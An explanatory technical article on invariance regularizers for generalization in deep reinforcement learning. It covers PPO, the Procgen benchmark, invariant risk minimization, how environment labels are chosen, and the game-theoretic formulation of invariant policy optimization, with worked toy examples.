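# Invariance regularizers across procedurally generated training levels in deep reinforcement learning

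## How agents memorize training levels, and what an invariance penalty is meant to do

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. It receives an observation, picks an action and gets a numerical reward, and training adjusts it to increase the total reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network picks the actions, often directly from images. Researchers commonly use video games to test these agents.

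Researchers long trained and tested deep reinforcement learning agents on the same game levels. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) pointed out that this reveals little about how an agent handles anything new. Procedural generation makes it possible to test that. An algorithm builds each level from an integer called the seed, and the same seed always produces the same level, so researchers can train an agent on some seeds and test it on others. Agents often do well on the training levels and badly on the test levels. One group of remedies, invariance regularizers, adds a term to the training objective that penalizes reliance on features that help in one part of the training data and mislead in another, or that reveal which level the agent is in.

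### Policy, value function and the PPO objective

The agents in this literature mostly share one design. An encoder, usually a convolutional network, turns the image $s$ into a feature vector $f = E_\theta(s)$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The policy, or actor, maps those features to a probability for every action, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$. The value function, or critic, predicts the reward still to come:

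$$V(s_t)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^k r_{t+k}\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward at each step, and the discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The advantage compares one action with the policy's average behavior in the same state:

$$A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the expected discounted reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. Because $Q$ isn't known exactly, algorithms estimate the advantage from the agent's rewards and the critic's predictions. The simplest estimate is $r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$, which is the reward for the step plus the critic's discounted predicted value of the next state, minus its predicted value of the current state.

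The standard training algorithm is proximal policy optimization, or PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced. PPO plays for a while with the current policy, then makes several passes of gradient updates over the recorded steps. During those passes the policy drifts away from the one that produced the data, so PPO weights each step by the ratio $\rho_t=\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)$ and clips it:

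$$L^{\text{CLIP}}=\mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\right)\right]$$

Suppose $\epsilon=0.2$ and an action with a positive advantage had an old probability of 0.30. Raising the probability to 0.36 increases the objective, but raising it further adds nothing. If the advantage is negative, lowering the probability below 0.24 adds nothing. Clipping removes the incentive for a large change but does not prevent one (*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, 2026). Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with no restraint on the update.

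The full objective adds two terms:

$$L^{\text{PPO}}=\mathbb{E}_t\left[L^{\text{CLIP}}_t-c_1\left(V_\theta(s_t)-V_t^{\text{target}}\right)^2+c_2\,S[\pi_\theta](s_t)\right]$$

The middle term is the value loss, which is the critic's squared error. The last term is an entropy bonus, which encourages exploration by rewarding the policy for spreading its probability over several actions. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ weight these two terms. The actor and critic commonly share an encoder, in which case the value loss also shapes the features the policy uses. No term in the formula depends on levels outside the training set.

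### The Procgen benchmark

Most experiments on this subject use Procgen, a suite of 16 games that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues built to measure generalization and described in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. In CoinRun the player runs and jumps to a coin at the far right; in Maze a mouse looks for cheese; in Heist a thief collects colored keys to reach a gem. Every game gives the agent 64×64 color images and 15 possible actions. The generator varies the layout, artwork, background and object positions. The games are deterministic given the seed, so a sequence of actions that wins a level once will win it every time.

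Procgen has a hard and an easy mode, and most work on invariance uses the easy one. In the easy-mode protocol, an agent trains on 200 levels for 25 million steps and is then tested on the full distribution of levels, with no further training. The agent gets about 125,000 steps per training level on average, which is ample time to learn each one. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) still follows this protocol and calls it standard.

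### Recognizing a level instead of playing it

A toy game shows how an agent can earn the maximum reward in training without learning the task. The agent starts on square 1 of a track and gets a reward of 10 for reaching square 6. The action "right" moves it one square, and "jump" moves it two. One square holds a pit. The training set has three levels.

| Background | Pit on square | Winning actions |
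|---|---|---|
| Desert | 3 | right, jump, right, right |
| Forest | 4 | right, right, jump, right |
| Night sky | 5 | right, right, right, jump |

One policy jumps when the pit is on the next square. Another ignores the pit and repeats what worked in training for each background and position, such as jumping from square 2 in the desert. Both score 10 on every training level, so the reward PPO maximizes does not favor the first. If the generator then combines backgrounds and pits at random, the first policy still scores 10. The second scores 10 only when a background appears with the same pit position as in training, which happens a third of the time, so it averages 3.3. In a desert level with the pit on square 4, it jumps from square 2 and lands in the pit.

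In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) trained an agent for 60 million steps on one hand-made level of a Zelda-like game. The agent scored 6.97 out of a possible 8 on that level. On the four other hand-made levels, it scored between −0.58 and 0.07, and it did worse than random play on three of them. They concluded that such policies merely memorize action sequences.

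Agents find it harder to memorize training levels when there are more of them. In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) scrambled the rewards at random, so the agent could learn them only by memorizing. It did this easily with one training seed, but with 100 it largely failed and instead learned what remained of the true reward. But good generalization requires many levels. In CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues found substantial overfitting below 4,000 training levels and noticeable overfitting even at 16,000. Across the Procgen games, closing the gap between training and test scores took as many as 10,000 levels.

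*Stack more levels* (Arimura, Li and Togelius, 2026) finds the same pattern in Super Mario. PPO agents were trained on generated levels and tested on 1,000 unseen ones, with a level counted as won if any of ten attempts succeeded. The most basic agent won 9.1% of the unseen levels after training on 100 levels, 46.2% after 1,000, 63.0% after 10,000 and 64.8% after 50,000. An agent with a bonus for killing enemies peaked at 10,000 levels and then got worse, possibly because total training time was fixed, so the agent visited each level less often. When a generator is available, adding levels is the obvious remedy for overfitting. Invariance methods are meant for when the supply of levels is limited, and 200 levels is well within the range where agents overfit.

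### The generalization gap and its units

The usual measure of the problem is the generalization gap, the average return on training levels minus the average return on unseen ones:

$$\text{gap}=\bar R_{\text{train}}-\bar R_{\text{test}}$$

For the second policy in the toy game, the gap is 10 − 3.3 = 6.7. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) reports returns for PPO under the easy protocol, averaged over ten runs. In these results, the gap varies widely from game to game.

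| Game | Training levels | Unseen levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 9.2 | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| Heist | 7.1 | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| Maze | 9.1 | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| Miner | 11.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| CoinRun | 9.4 | 8.6 | 0.8 |
| BossFight | 8.0 | 7.4 | 0.6 |

An agent that has learned nothing has no generalization gap, so a small gap alone does not show that training worked. Keshari (2026) argues in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* that returns on both training and unseen levels should be compared with those of random play. After 25 million steps on Heist, PPO averaged 6.94 on training levels and 3.00 on unseen levels, compared with 3.54 and 3.15 for random play. The agent had learned something about the training levels, but none of it measurably carried over to unseen ones.

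Test scores also depend on how the agent chooses actions. In Miner, Keshari sampled actions from the policy's probabilities and got 5.93 on unseen levels. With the same trained networks, always taking the most probable action gave 0.60, about half the score of random play. These agents had trained for only 8 million steps and were weaker than usual. In the audit, all eleven released Procgen codebases that test policies on unseen levels sample actions, including Raileanu and Fergus's, so their scores are comparable at least in this respect.

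Returns in different games are not comparable, so papers rescale them before averaging. The Procgen benchmark uses $(R-R_{\min})/(R_{\max}-R_{\min})$, where $R_{\min}$ is the return of a policy trained on blanked-out images and $R_{\max}$ is roughly the best attainable return. For easy Heist, $R_{\min}=3.5$ and $R_{\max}=10$, so PPO's return of 2.5 on unseen levels is lower than that of the policy trained on blanked-out images and normalizes to −0.15.

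Papers on invariance more often give PPO-normalized scores, which express a method's return as a percentage of PPO's. *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) reports that its method, UCB-DrAC, improves on PPO by 19% in training and 40% at test, and these results appear elsewhere as scores of 118.9 and 139.7. The training and test scores have different baselines, so a test score above the training score does not mean that the agent plays better on new levels, and the difference between the two is not the generalization gap. Games in which PPO does badly also have a large effect on the overall score. Going from 3.7 to 7.4 in BigFish doubles the score for that game, while the same 3.7 points in StarPilot, where PPO already gets 24.9, add about 15%.

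### Invariant risk minimization

The idea behind the regularizers comes from supervised learning. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates it with a classifier that has to tell cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so the classifier learns to rely on the landscape and fails on a cow on a beach. Suppose the photographs come from two countries, and 80% of the cow photographs from one show pasture, compared with 90% from the other. The link between cows and grass is then strong but varies between countries, while the link between cows and their shape is the same in both.

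Invariant risk minimization, or IRM, turns this into a rule: find features on which one and the same predictor is optimal in every training environment. An environment here is a part of the data collected under its own conditions. With $\Phi$ for the function that computes the features, $w$ for the predictor on top, and $R^e$ for the average error in environment $e$, the problem has two levels:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e}R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e$$

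The upper level minimizes total error, as ordinary training does. The lower level restricts the choice to pairs of features and predictor for which no other predictor on the same features would have lower error in any single environment.

The Colored MNIST experiment shows why the constraint works against an unstable feature. Arjovsky and colleagues labeled images of handwritten digits "low" or "high" and flipped a quarter of the labels, so that a digit's shape gives the right label 75% of the time. They then colored the images so that color matched the label in 80% of cases in one training environment, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test environment. Color is the better clue in the pooled training data, but the probability that it matches the label differs between the two training environments, so no single predictor that uses color can be optimal in both. For shape, that probability is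 75% in both. Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy on the training environments and 17.1% at test. IRM had lower training accuracy, at 70.8%, but reached 66.9% at test, not far below the 73.0% of a model that saw only gray images.

A feature that predicts well in one environment and badly in another is suspect because its usefulness depends on how the data were collected, which may change again. Comparing environments can expose a background as such a feature only if its usefulness differs between them, so how one divides the training levels into environments matters a great deal.

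*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) describes the two-level problem as highly non-convex and difficult to solve. Practical methods therefore tend to replace the constraint with a penalty. In reinforcement learning the objective then takes the general form

$$L^{\text{PPO}}-\alpha\,P(\theta)$$

where $P$ measures some failure of invariance and $\alpha$ sets its price. In the toy game the two policies tie on training return, and the penalty is there to break the tie in favor of the one that looks for the pit.

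The methods fall into three families. Invariant policy optimization (Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar, 2020) applies the IRM constraint to actions. It searches for features on which one policy is optimal in every training domain, where a domain is a group of levels that share a factor such as the color of a key. Adversarial methods train a second network to predict from the encoder's features which domain or level a frame belongs to, or how far the episode has advanced, and train the encoder to make those predictions fail. Decoupling methods, such as the one by Raileanu and Fergus, use separate networks for the policy and the value function, because predicting future reward can require information about the particular level, such as its length, that choosing the next action does not.

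## What each method treats as an environment

Invariance methods compare parts of the training data, which the researcher divides using a variable called the environment label. The choice of label largely determines which cues a method can remove. Invariant policy optimization (IPO) uses a factor such as the color of a key as its label. *Domain Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Li, François-Lavet and colleagues, 2021) introduced DARL, which uses the background image. Raileanu and Fergus's invariant decoupled advantage actor-critic (IDAAC) has no environment label and instead uses the order of frames within an episode.

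Sonar and colleagues use "domain" for what IRM calls an "environment", and they use "environment" for a single layout within a domain.

### Contextual and block decision processes

A Markov decision process, or MDP, consists of states, actions, a rule for moving between states, a reward function and a distribution of starting states. To describe a whole collection of levels, researchers add a context $c$, which stays the same throughout an episode:

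$$P(s_{t+1},c_{t+1}\mid s_t,c_t,a_t)=0\quad\text{if } c_{t+1}\neq c_t$$

The result is a contextual MDP. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines it so that the context can affect the transitions, the reward, the starting state and the observation map, which turns a state into an image. Only the set of actions has to stay fixed. Each Procgen game is one contextual MDP, with the seed as its context. The agent never sees the seed, so it always has incomplete information, even when the screen shows the entire level (Garcin, Doran and colleagues, 2024, *DRED*).

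This definition is too loose to support much theory. Kirk and colleagues think that it is almost certainly impossible to prove guarantees about learning using this definition alone, because one can easily design contexts where nothing learned from other contexts helps.

A block MDP places stricter limits on how environments can differ. In the version in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle et al., 2020), all environments share the same hidden states $s$, actions, transition probabilities $p(s'\mid s,a)$ and reward function. They differ only in the emission function $q_e(x\mid s)$, which produces the observation $x$ in environment $e$. For a robot washing dishes, new wallpaper changes only the emission function. Each observation must also identify a single hidden state, which must be the same in every environment that can produce that observation. Otherwise, one image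 could come from two states with different values, and no function of the image could predict both correctly.

Zhang and colleagues also allow a relaxed version, in which irrelevant parts of the image can have different dynamics in each environment, provided they don't affect the expected reward. For their causal results, they further assume that each environment is an intervention on a single variable of the observation, which would allow changing the wallpaper but not the wallpaper and the floor plan together.

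In a block MDP, an invariant policy always exists, because the agent can infer the hidden state from the image and act on it. This isn't guaranteed in a contextual MDP. *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Irpan and Song, 2019) proposes that benchmarks should be required to have a single policy that is optimal in all training and test tasks. As Irpan summarizes in *Recent RL Papers I've Worked On* (2019), this means that if the dynamics change, the policy must be able to observe the change.

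### The labels in IPO, DARL and IDAAC

The table lists the labels in the main experiments, with a classifier of the seed for comparison.

| Method | Label | Training environments | What differs between them | What they share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO, grid worlds | Key color | 2, with 24 layouts each | Observation map | Dynamics, reward |
| IPO, doors | Hinge friction | 2, with 24 and 8 simulations | Dynamics | Observation map, reward |
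| IPO, linear control | Distractor matrix | 2 to 10 | Observation map | Dynamics, cost |
| DARL | Background image | 4 | Observation map | Hidden states, dynamics, reward |
| IDAAC | None (order of two frames) | 200 unlabeled levels | Appearance, layout, length, dynamics | Actions, high-level goal |
| Seed classifier | Seed | 200, with one level each | As for IDAAC | As for IDAAC |

IPO's definition of a domain is broad. Domains may differ in their dynamics, observation map and reward, and even in their hidden states. They have to share only the actions and the space of possible observations. Each domain also has its own distribution of layouts, so the starting states can differ too. Sonar and colleagues want a policy that does well in its worst domain, including domains it has never trained on:

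$$R^{\text{all}}(\pi)=\min_{d\in D_{\text{all}}}R^d(\pi)$$

Here $R^d(\pi)$ is the policy's expected total reward in domain $d$. It may be impossible to find such a policy without assuming something about how the training domains relate to the others. IPO assumes that the training domains are different causal interventions that leave the optimal actions unchanged. An intervention changes how one or more variables are generated and leaves the other mechanisms alone. Recoloring a key meets this condition because the agent should still fetch the key and open the door. If green keys opened the door and red keys jammed it, the best action would depend on color, and a policy that ignored color would fail.

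The linear control problem satisfies the condition by construction. The agent observes

$$o_t=\begin{bmatrix}W_c\\ W_d\end{bmatrix}s_t$$

where $W_c s_t$ contains everything it needs to know about the state. $W_d s_t$ is a distractor of 100 to 2,000 numbers. Each domain has its own $W_d$, so a controller that reads the state from the distractor works in one domain and goes wrong in the next.

The doors fit less well because friction affects how a door responds to a push, so the label changes the dynamics. The robot observes the position and velocity of its gripper and the position of the handle, but not the friction. Hooking the handle may be a good strategy at both training values, 0 and 0.1, but the optimal torques may differ. By Irpan's rule, the robot should be able to observe the difference in friction.

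DARL's setting is close to a pure block MDP. The agent trains by controlling simulated bodies in front of four still backgrounds, and Li and colleagues then test it on two others that differ in colors and line shapes. They assume that the dynamics and reward can be defined on features in a way that is the same for every background, which implies that one policy can be optimal for all of them. The environment label is the background, so each training frame must be labeled with the background it has.

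In IDAAC, every seed is formally its own decision process, but the training loss never uses the seed. IDAAC trains an adversarial network to predict which of two frames from the same episode came first. This task is only indirectly related to levels. Levels differ in length, so features that reveal how many steps remain also reveal something about the level. In two levels of the game Ninja with equivalent opening positions, PPO needed 24 steps to finish one and 50 to finish the other.

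### Why a seed is an awkward label

Every Procgen level comes with a seed that could serve as a ready-made environment label, but the seed controls the layout, artwork and objects all at once. In Chaser, one of the games that Cobbe and colleagues built, even the enemies' pseudorandom decisions depend on it. This may be why sources disagree about what varies in Procgen. Kirk and colleagues list only observations and states, while Raileanu and Fergus include the dynamics.

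Tan, Wang and Wang (2023) describe the seed in *C-Procgen* as essentially a numerical identifier that lacks information about what the level contains. The levels generated from seeds 17 and 18 need not have more in common than those from seeds 17 and 180. Levels in the same mode can also differ greatly in difficulty, and some easy-mode levels are harder than some hard-mode ones. If hiding the seed improves the agent's performance, the result doesn't show whether the agent stopped using the background, the layout or something else. Kirk and colleagues note that measuring generalization along one such factor would take significant work, either to label the generated levels or to take the generator apart.

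The same mixing affects test scores. Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026) built *KAGE-Bench*, a simple platform game, to vary the factors separately. Its 34 pairs of training and test settings are each designed to isolate one kind of visual change, while the dynamics and rewards stay the same. Changing the background or the lighting and color often made a standard PPO agent's success rate collapse, while changing the appearance of the agent's character did comparatively little harm. In this game, at least, labeling environments by background would be more useful than labeling them by the character's appearance.

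Another difficulty is that each seed class holds only one level. A red-key domain contains 24 layouts, so a policy has to handle different layouts to do well there. In a one-level class, the optimal policy may rely on a trick that works only in that level. Garcin and colleagues give an example in which the agent sees only neighboring squares and should follow blue tiles to a goal. One training level has a shortcut, so an agent that recognizes this level from its first observation can finish sooner by ignoring the tiles. If a new level starts with the same observation but has no shortcut, the agent is likely to go wrong. Requiring a policy to be optimal in every training level would favor taking the shortcut over following the tiles, which is the rule that transfers to new levels.

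An adversarial method would instead use the seed as the label that a 200-class classifier tries to predict from the features. On features from ordinary PPO agents, a linear classifier identified the level 49% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. The problem is that some of the information that distinguishes levels also matters for playing them.

### The same 200 levels under three splits

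For example, a larger version of the toy game with the pits could have 200 levels, 100 in the desert and 100 in the forest. In each group, half the levels have a short track of 6 squares and half have a long track of 12. Every level has one pit and its own pattern of pebbles, which stays visible throughout. A perfect player finishes a short level in 4 actions and a long one in 10. It only needs to know whether the pit is on the next square.

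An adversary tries to predict the label from the agent's features for one random frame from each level. Training penalizes the encoder for any features that help the adversary.

| Split | Classes | Background | Track length | Pebbles | Pit on next square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By seed | 200, with 1 level each | Penalized | Penalized | Penalized | Slightly penalized |
| By background | 2, with 100 levels each | Penalized | Untouched | Penalized only if they reveal the background | Untouched |
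| By length | 2, with 100 levels each | Untouched | Penalized | Penalized only if they reveal the length | Slightly penalized |

The seed split penalizes every cue that a memorizing policy could use, but it also penalizes the one useful feature, which is whether the pit is on the next square. This is true in 1 of 4 frames from a short level and 1 of 10 frames from a long one. An adversary given only this feature can therefore predict the level's length with 57.5% accuracy instead of 50%, which helps it predict the seed. A stronger penalty on differences across levels does more to suppress the feature the policy needs.

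Splitting the levels by background doesn't push the encoder to discard the pit, because pits are equally common in deserts and forests. But the encoder can still memorize a lot about individual levels. Identifying one of 200 equally likely levels takes $\log_2 200\approx 7.6$ bits, and the background accounts for only one of them. The encoder could use the pebbles to number the levels from 1 to 100 within each background. That number wouldn't help the adversary predict the background, but it would narrow 200 levels down to two.

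Splitting levels by length has the same weakness, because the agent can still tell desert levels from forest levels. The split does stop features from showing whether a level is long or short, which is the cue Raileanu and Fergus worry about.

These results depend on the factors being balanced. If 80 of the desert levels were short and 80 of the forest levels were long, an adversary could predict the background from the length with 80% accuracy, so the background split would also penalize length. With only 200 real levels, some accidental correlations like this are likely.

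Hiding the order of frames, as IDAAC does, would penalize features that reveal how far along the track the agent is. It wouldn't directly penalize features of the background or the pebbles in this game, because both look the same in the two frames being compared. In Procgen, backgrounds can change during a level, so they may reveal progress.

IRM needs a different kind of split, with deserts and forests in both environments but a different relationship between background and correct action in each. In Colored MNIST, for example, both environments contained both colors, but color predicted the label better in one than in the other. If one environment holds all the deserts and the other all the forests, the background never varies within an environment. A policy that memorizes one routine for deserts and another for forests can then be optimal in both, so the constraint doesn't rule it out.

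### When nobody supplies the label

The most direct way to get a factor label for Procgen is to expose the generator's parameters. C-Procgen, a modified version by Tan and colleagues, exposes more than 200 across the 16 games. In Ninja, researchers can set the minimum and maximum number of sections, which would let them split levels by length. For games that draw a parameter at random, another function reports the context of each episode. The modified games take about 10% longer per step. The release doesn't include a standard evaluation protocol, so results from different studies may be hard to compare.

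Other recent work infers the split from the data, most simply by clustering. *A Unified Invariant Learning Framework for Graph Classification* (2025) groups graphs with k-means, an algorithm that clusters nearby points, and uses the cluster numbers as environment labels. *ConTraIRL* (2026), which learns from expert demonstrations, clusters the joint states from robot movements recorded under different dynamics. It then assigns each movement to the cluster that contains most of its states. The inferred labels matched the true ones for 95.6% of movements.

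That figure is high, but the task was easier than finding environments among game levels. The researchers set the number of clusters to the true number of dynamics factors, and they gave the algorithm only joint measurements because they knew the variation was in the joints. The equivalent in Procgen would be knowing in advance that the background is the problem and how many kinds of background there are. Without that knowledge, k-means might group levels by whatever dominates the image, whether or not it misleads the policy.

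*Environment Inference for Learning Generalizable Dynamical System* (2025) assumes less. It chooses the environment assignments $\hat{\mathbf e}$ together with the model's parameters $\theta$ and $\phi$, so as to minimize the prediction error:

$$\hat{\mathbf e}^*,\theta^*,\phi^*=\arg\min_{\hat{\mathbf e},\,\theta,\,\phi}R_{\hat{\mathbf e}}(\theta,\phi)$$

The number of environments is also unknown. Environments fixed before training may stop suiting the features as the features change, and the mismatch then lasts for the rest of training. *ProME* (2026) therefore constructs environments as part of learning the features. It still needs group labels for its validation data, but not for its training data.

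An inferred split also has to produce environments that differ enough. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, analyze a supervised problem in which the invariant information occupies $k$ of $d$ dimensions. With $|\mathcal E|$ environments and a parameter $\gamma$ for how far apart they are, the amount of data at which recovery becomes possible scales as

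$$n^*\propto\frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal E|\,\gamma^2}$$

Halving the separation thus quadruples the data required. Randomly dividing the 200 toy levels into two groups would give both groups much the same mix of backgrounds and lengths, leaving almost no difference to compare. Even with enough data, the invariant information may be impractical to find. Zhou and colleagues construct cases in which an exhaustive search would find it but, under an assumption about computational hardness, no efficient algorithm can.

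Some reinforcement learning methods infer the context to adapt to it rather than to learn a policy that is invariant to it. In *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025), the hidden context changes only physical properties such as gravity and friction, and the agent estimates it from its recent experience. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (2025) also infers an unknown context from data, but its definition of context includes obstacle positions, layouts and seeds. For the door robot, adapting would mean estimating the friction from how the door moves and adjusting the push, whereas IPO trains one policy to work at any friction.

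## Invariant policy optimization: one policy that is optimal in every domain

Invariant policy optimization (IPO) searches for features on which a single policy is optimal in every training domain. Sonar and colleagues hope these features capture the causes of an action's success, such as a key's position, and omit properties that were only correlated with success in training, such as the key's color.

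### The constrained problem

A representation $\Phi$ turns the observation $o$ into features, and an action-predictor $\pi$ turns the features into an action, so the agent's full policy is $\pi\circ\Phi$. With $n_d$ training domains, and $R^d$ for the expected total reward in domain $d$, IPO's problem is

$$\max_{\Phi,\,\pi}\ \sum_{d=1}^{n_d}R^d(\pi\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \pi\in\arg\max_{\bar\pi}R^d(\bar\pi\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } d$$

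Without the constraint, this is ordinary training on the pooled domains. The constraint requires $\pi$ to do at least as well in each domain as any other predictor that uses the same features. Suppose the agent can't see the key, but it can see a lamp. In one domain the lamp is usually lit when the key is on the left, and in the other it is usually lit when the key is on the right. If $\Phi$ passes on the state of the lamp, the best response to a lit lamp is to go left in the first domain and right in the second, so no single $\pi$ can be optimal in both. Dropping the lamp from $\Phi$ removes this conflict.

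The constraint still allows a policy that memorizes a separate routine for each key color. Checking it directly also takes a lot of computation, because each change to $\Phi$ would require finding the best policy for every domain again.

### Turning the constraint into a game

Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, found a way around that search for classifiers, and IPO adapts it to policies. Each domain gets its own policy $\pi^d$, but the agent always acts by the average of them all:

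$$\pi^{\text{av}}=\frac{1}{n_d}\sum_{d=1}^{n_d}\pi^d$$

The constraint then becomes

$$\pi^d\in\arg\max_{\bar\pi^d}R^d\!\left(\frac{1}{n_d}\Big[\bar\pi^d\circ\Phi+\sum_{i\neq d}\pi^i\circ\Phi\Big]\right)\ \text{ for every } d$$

Each domain is a player in a game. A player controls only its own policy, and its payoff is the return that the average policy earns in its domain. The constraint holds at a pure Nash equilibrium, where no player can increase its payoff by changing only its own policy.

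The main theorem of IRM Games states that the averages at these equilibria are exactly the invariant predictors. The proof is short. Suppose the average is already optimal in every domain. A player who changes its policy only produces a different average, which can't do better in that player's domain, so nobody gains by moving. Conversely, suppose the players are at an equilibrium but some other predictor $w'$ would do better in domain $e$. Player $e$ could then choose

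$$\tilde w^e=n_d\,w'-\sum_{q\neq e}w^q$$

which makes the average exactly $w'$. The player would gain, so this wasn't an equilibrium after all.

The argument requires affine closure, which means that adding the players' functions together or multiplying them by any number gives another function in the permitted class. Linear functions satisfy this condition. ReLU networks of arbitrary depth satisfy it only approximately, although Ahuja and colleagues argue that this is enough. The theorem doesn't require linearity or a convex loss, but it doesn't show that an equilibrium exists or that training will reach one.

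### The training algorithm

IPO searches for an equilibrium by letting the players take turns, a procedure called best-response dynamics:

1. Set the representation. In the fixed version, $\Phi$ is the identity, so every policy receives the raw observation. In the variable version, one iteration of PPO adjusts $\Phi$ to raise the average policy's total return over all domains.
2. Take one domain $d$ and run PPO on the return that the average policy earns there. Update only $\pi^d$ and keep the other policies fixed.
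3. Recompute the average, and repeat step 2 for the next domain.
4. After $K$ rounds through all the domains, go back to step 1.

Each turn moves a policy only part of the way toward its best response. In the actor-critic version, every domain also has its own critic. After training, the agent uses the average policy everywhere, so it doesn't need to know which domain it is in.

For discrete actions, each policy gives every action a score. IPO averages the scores and then converts them into probabilities with a softmax. For example, if one policy scores left and right at 2 and 0, and the other scores them at 0 and 1, the averages are 1 and 0.5, and the agent goes left 62% of the time. For continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's gripper, each policy gives the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian, and IPO averages the means and the standard deviations separately.

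With $\Phi$ fixed to the identity, the policy receives both the causal features $o_c$ and the irrelevant features $o_{nc}$, which can mislead it. Sonar and colleagues argue that the policy can still learn to ignore $o_{nc}$. They used the fixed version for the keys and the doors, after finding no significant benefit from updating $\Phi$ in linear control.

### How two players cancel a spurious input

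A small example shows how the game can remove a misleading input. A cart steers by a weighted sum of two inputs, and its reward falls with the squared steering error. One input is the cart's distance from the center line, for which the best weight is the same in both domains. The other is the brightness of the room, which doesn't affect the cart but is correlated with a draft that the cart can't sense. The best weight on brightness is +1 in domain 1 and −0.5 in domain 2. The two inputs are uncorrelated, so each weight can be considered separately.

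Player 1's best response to player 2's weight $w_2$ is $w_1=2\cdot 1-w_2$, which brings the average of the two weights to 1. Player 2's best response to $w_1$ is $w_2=2\cdot(-0.5)-w_1$, which brings the average to −0.5. Suppose each weight must stay between −4 and 4.

| Turn | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Average weight on brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Player 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Player 2 | 2 | −3 | −0.5 |
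| Player 1 | 4 (limit) | −3 | 0.5 |
| Player 2 | 4 | −4 (limit) | 0 |

Neither player can now improve its payoff. Both policies depend heavily on brightness, but in opposite directions, so their average does not depend on it. Training on pooled data, with equal amounts from each domain and equally variable brightness, would have given brightness a weight of 0.25.

The result is different if the best brightness weights have the same sign. If they are +1 and +0.5, the game ends at $w_1=4$ and $w_2=-3$, which average to 0.5. The cart still relies on brightness, though less than it would with the weight of 0.75 learned from pooled data. The best weight for the distance input is the same for both players, so it stays at that value.

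Without the limit, player 1 would move to 5, player 2 to −6, player 1 to 8 and so on, while the average jumped between 1 and −0.5 forever. *Linear Regression Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and Dhurandhar, 2020) proves this pattern for two environments, using the sum of the players' weights instead of their average. If the environments have different optimal weights and there is no limit, no equilibrium exists. With a limit, and if the inputs whose optimal weights differ are uncorrelated with all the others, the combined weight on each of those inputs is zero when its two optimal weights have opposite signs. When they have the same sign, the combined weight equals the one closer to zero.

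They also ran a regression with one causal and one spurious input, whose ideal weights were 1 and 0 respectively. Unlimited players ended with weights of 0.34 and 0.67, the same as pooled training. With a limit of 2, the players reached 0.95 and 0.05.

The theorem from IRM Games therefore doesn't apply to the cancellation in the cart example. Limiting the weights breaks affine closure, and the average of zero isn't optimal in either domain when the cart can see the brightness. That average is a compromise, but it is useful if the correlation with brightness may change again.

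The same issue arises in the IRM Games image experiments. In Colored MNIST, a classifier that sees the color should rely on it more in one training environment than in the other. With $\Phi$ fixed to the identity, no classifier is therefore optimal in both environments, and the game has no equilibrium. Yet the version with fixed $\Phi$ reached 59.9% test accuracy, compared with 10.5% for pooled training and 62.8% for IRM. Its standard deviation over ten runs was 2.7 points, compared with 9.6 for IRM.

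The stopping rule helps explain this. In a version with images of clothing, training accuracy swung between about 88%, when the ensemble followed color, and about 75%, when it mostly ignored it. Ahuja and colleagues stopped training when accuracy was low, using a threshold they chose by looking at the training curve. *FL Games* (2022) instead reduces the swings by having each player respond to the other players' past strategies, all weighted equally. IPO, as Sonar and colleagues describe it, uses neither remedy, sets no explicit limit on the weights, and runs for a set number of iterations.

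### What carries over from classifiers to policies

Sonar and colleagues state that the results from IRM Games carry over because the two problems have the same form. This is largely right for the main theorem, whose proof uses only the fact that a player's payoff depends on the average. That holds for both game scores and classification errors. Action scores also meet the closure condition, since they can be any number.

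Standard deviations don't, because they have to be positive. If the best standard deviation in one domain is 0.1 and the other player outputs 0.5, the first player can't bring the average below 0.25. So an equilibrium for the door-opening robot might not be an invariant policy.

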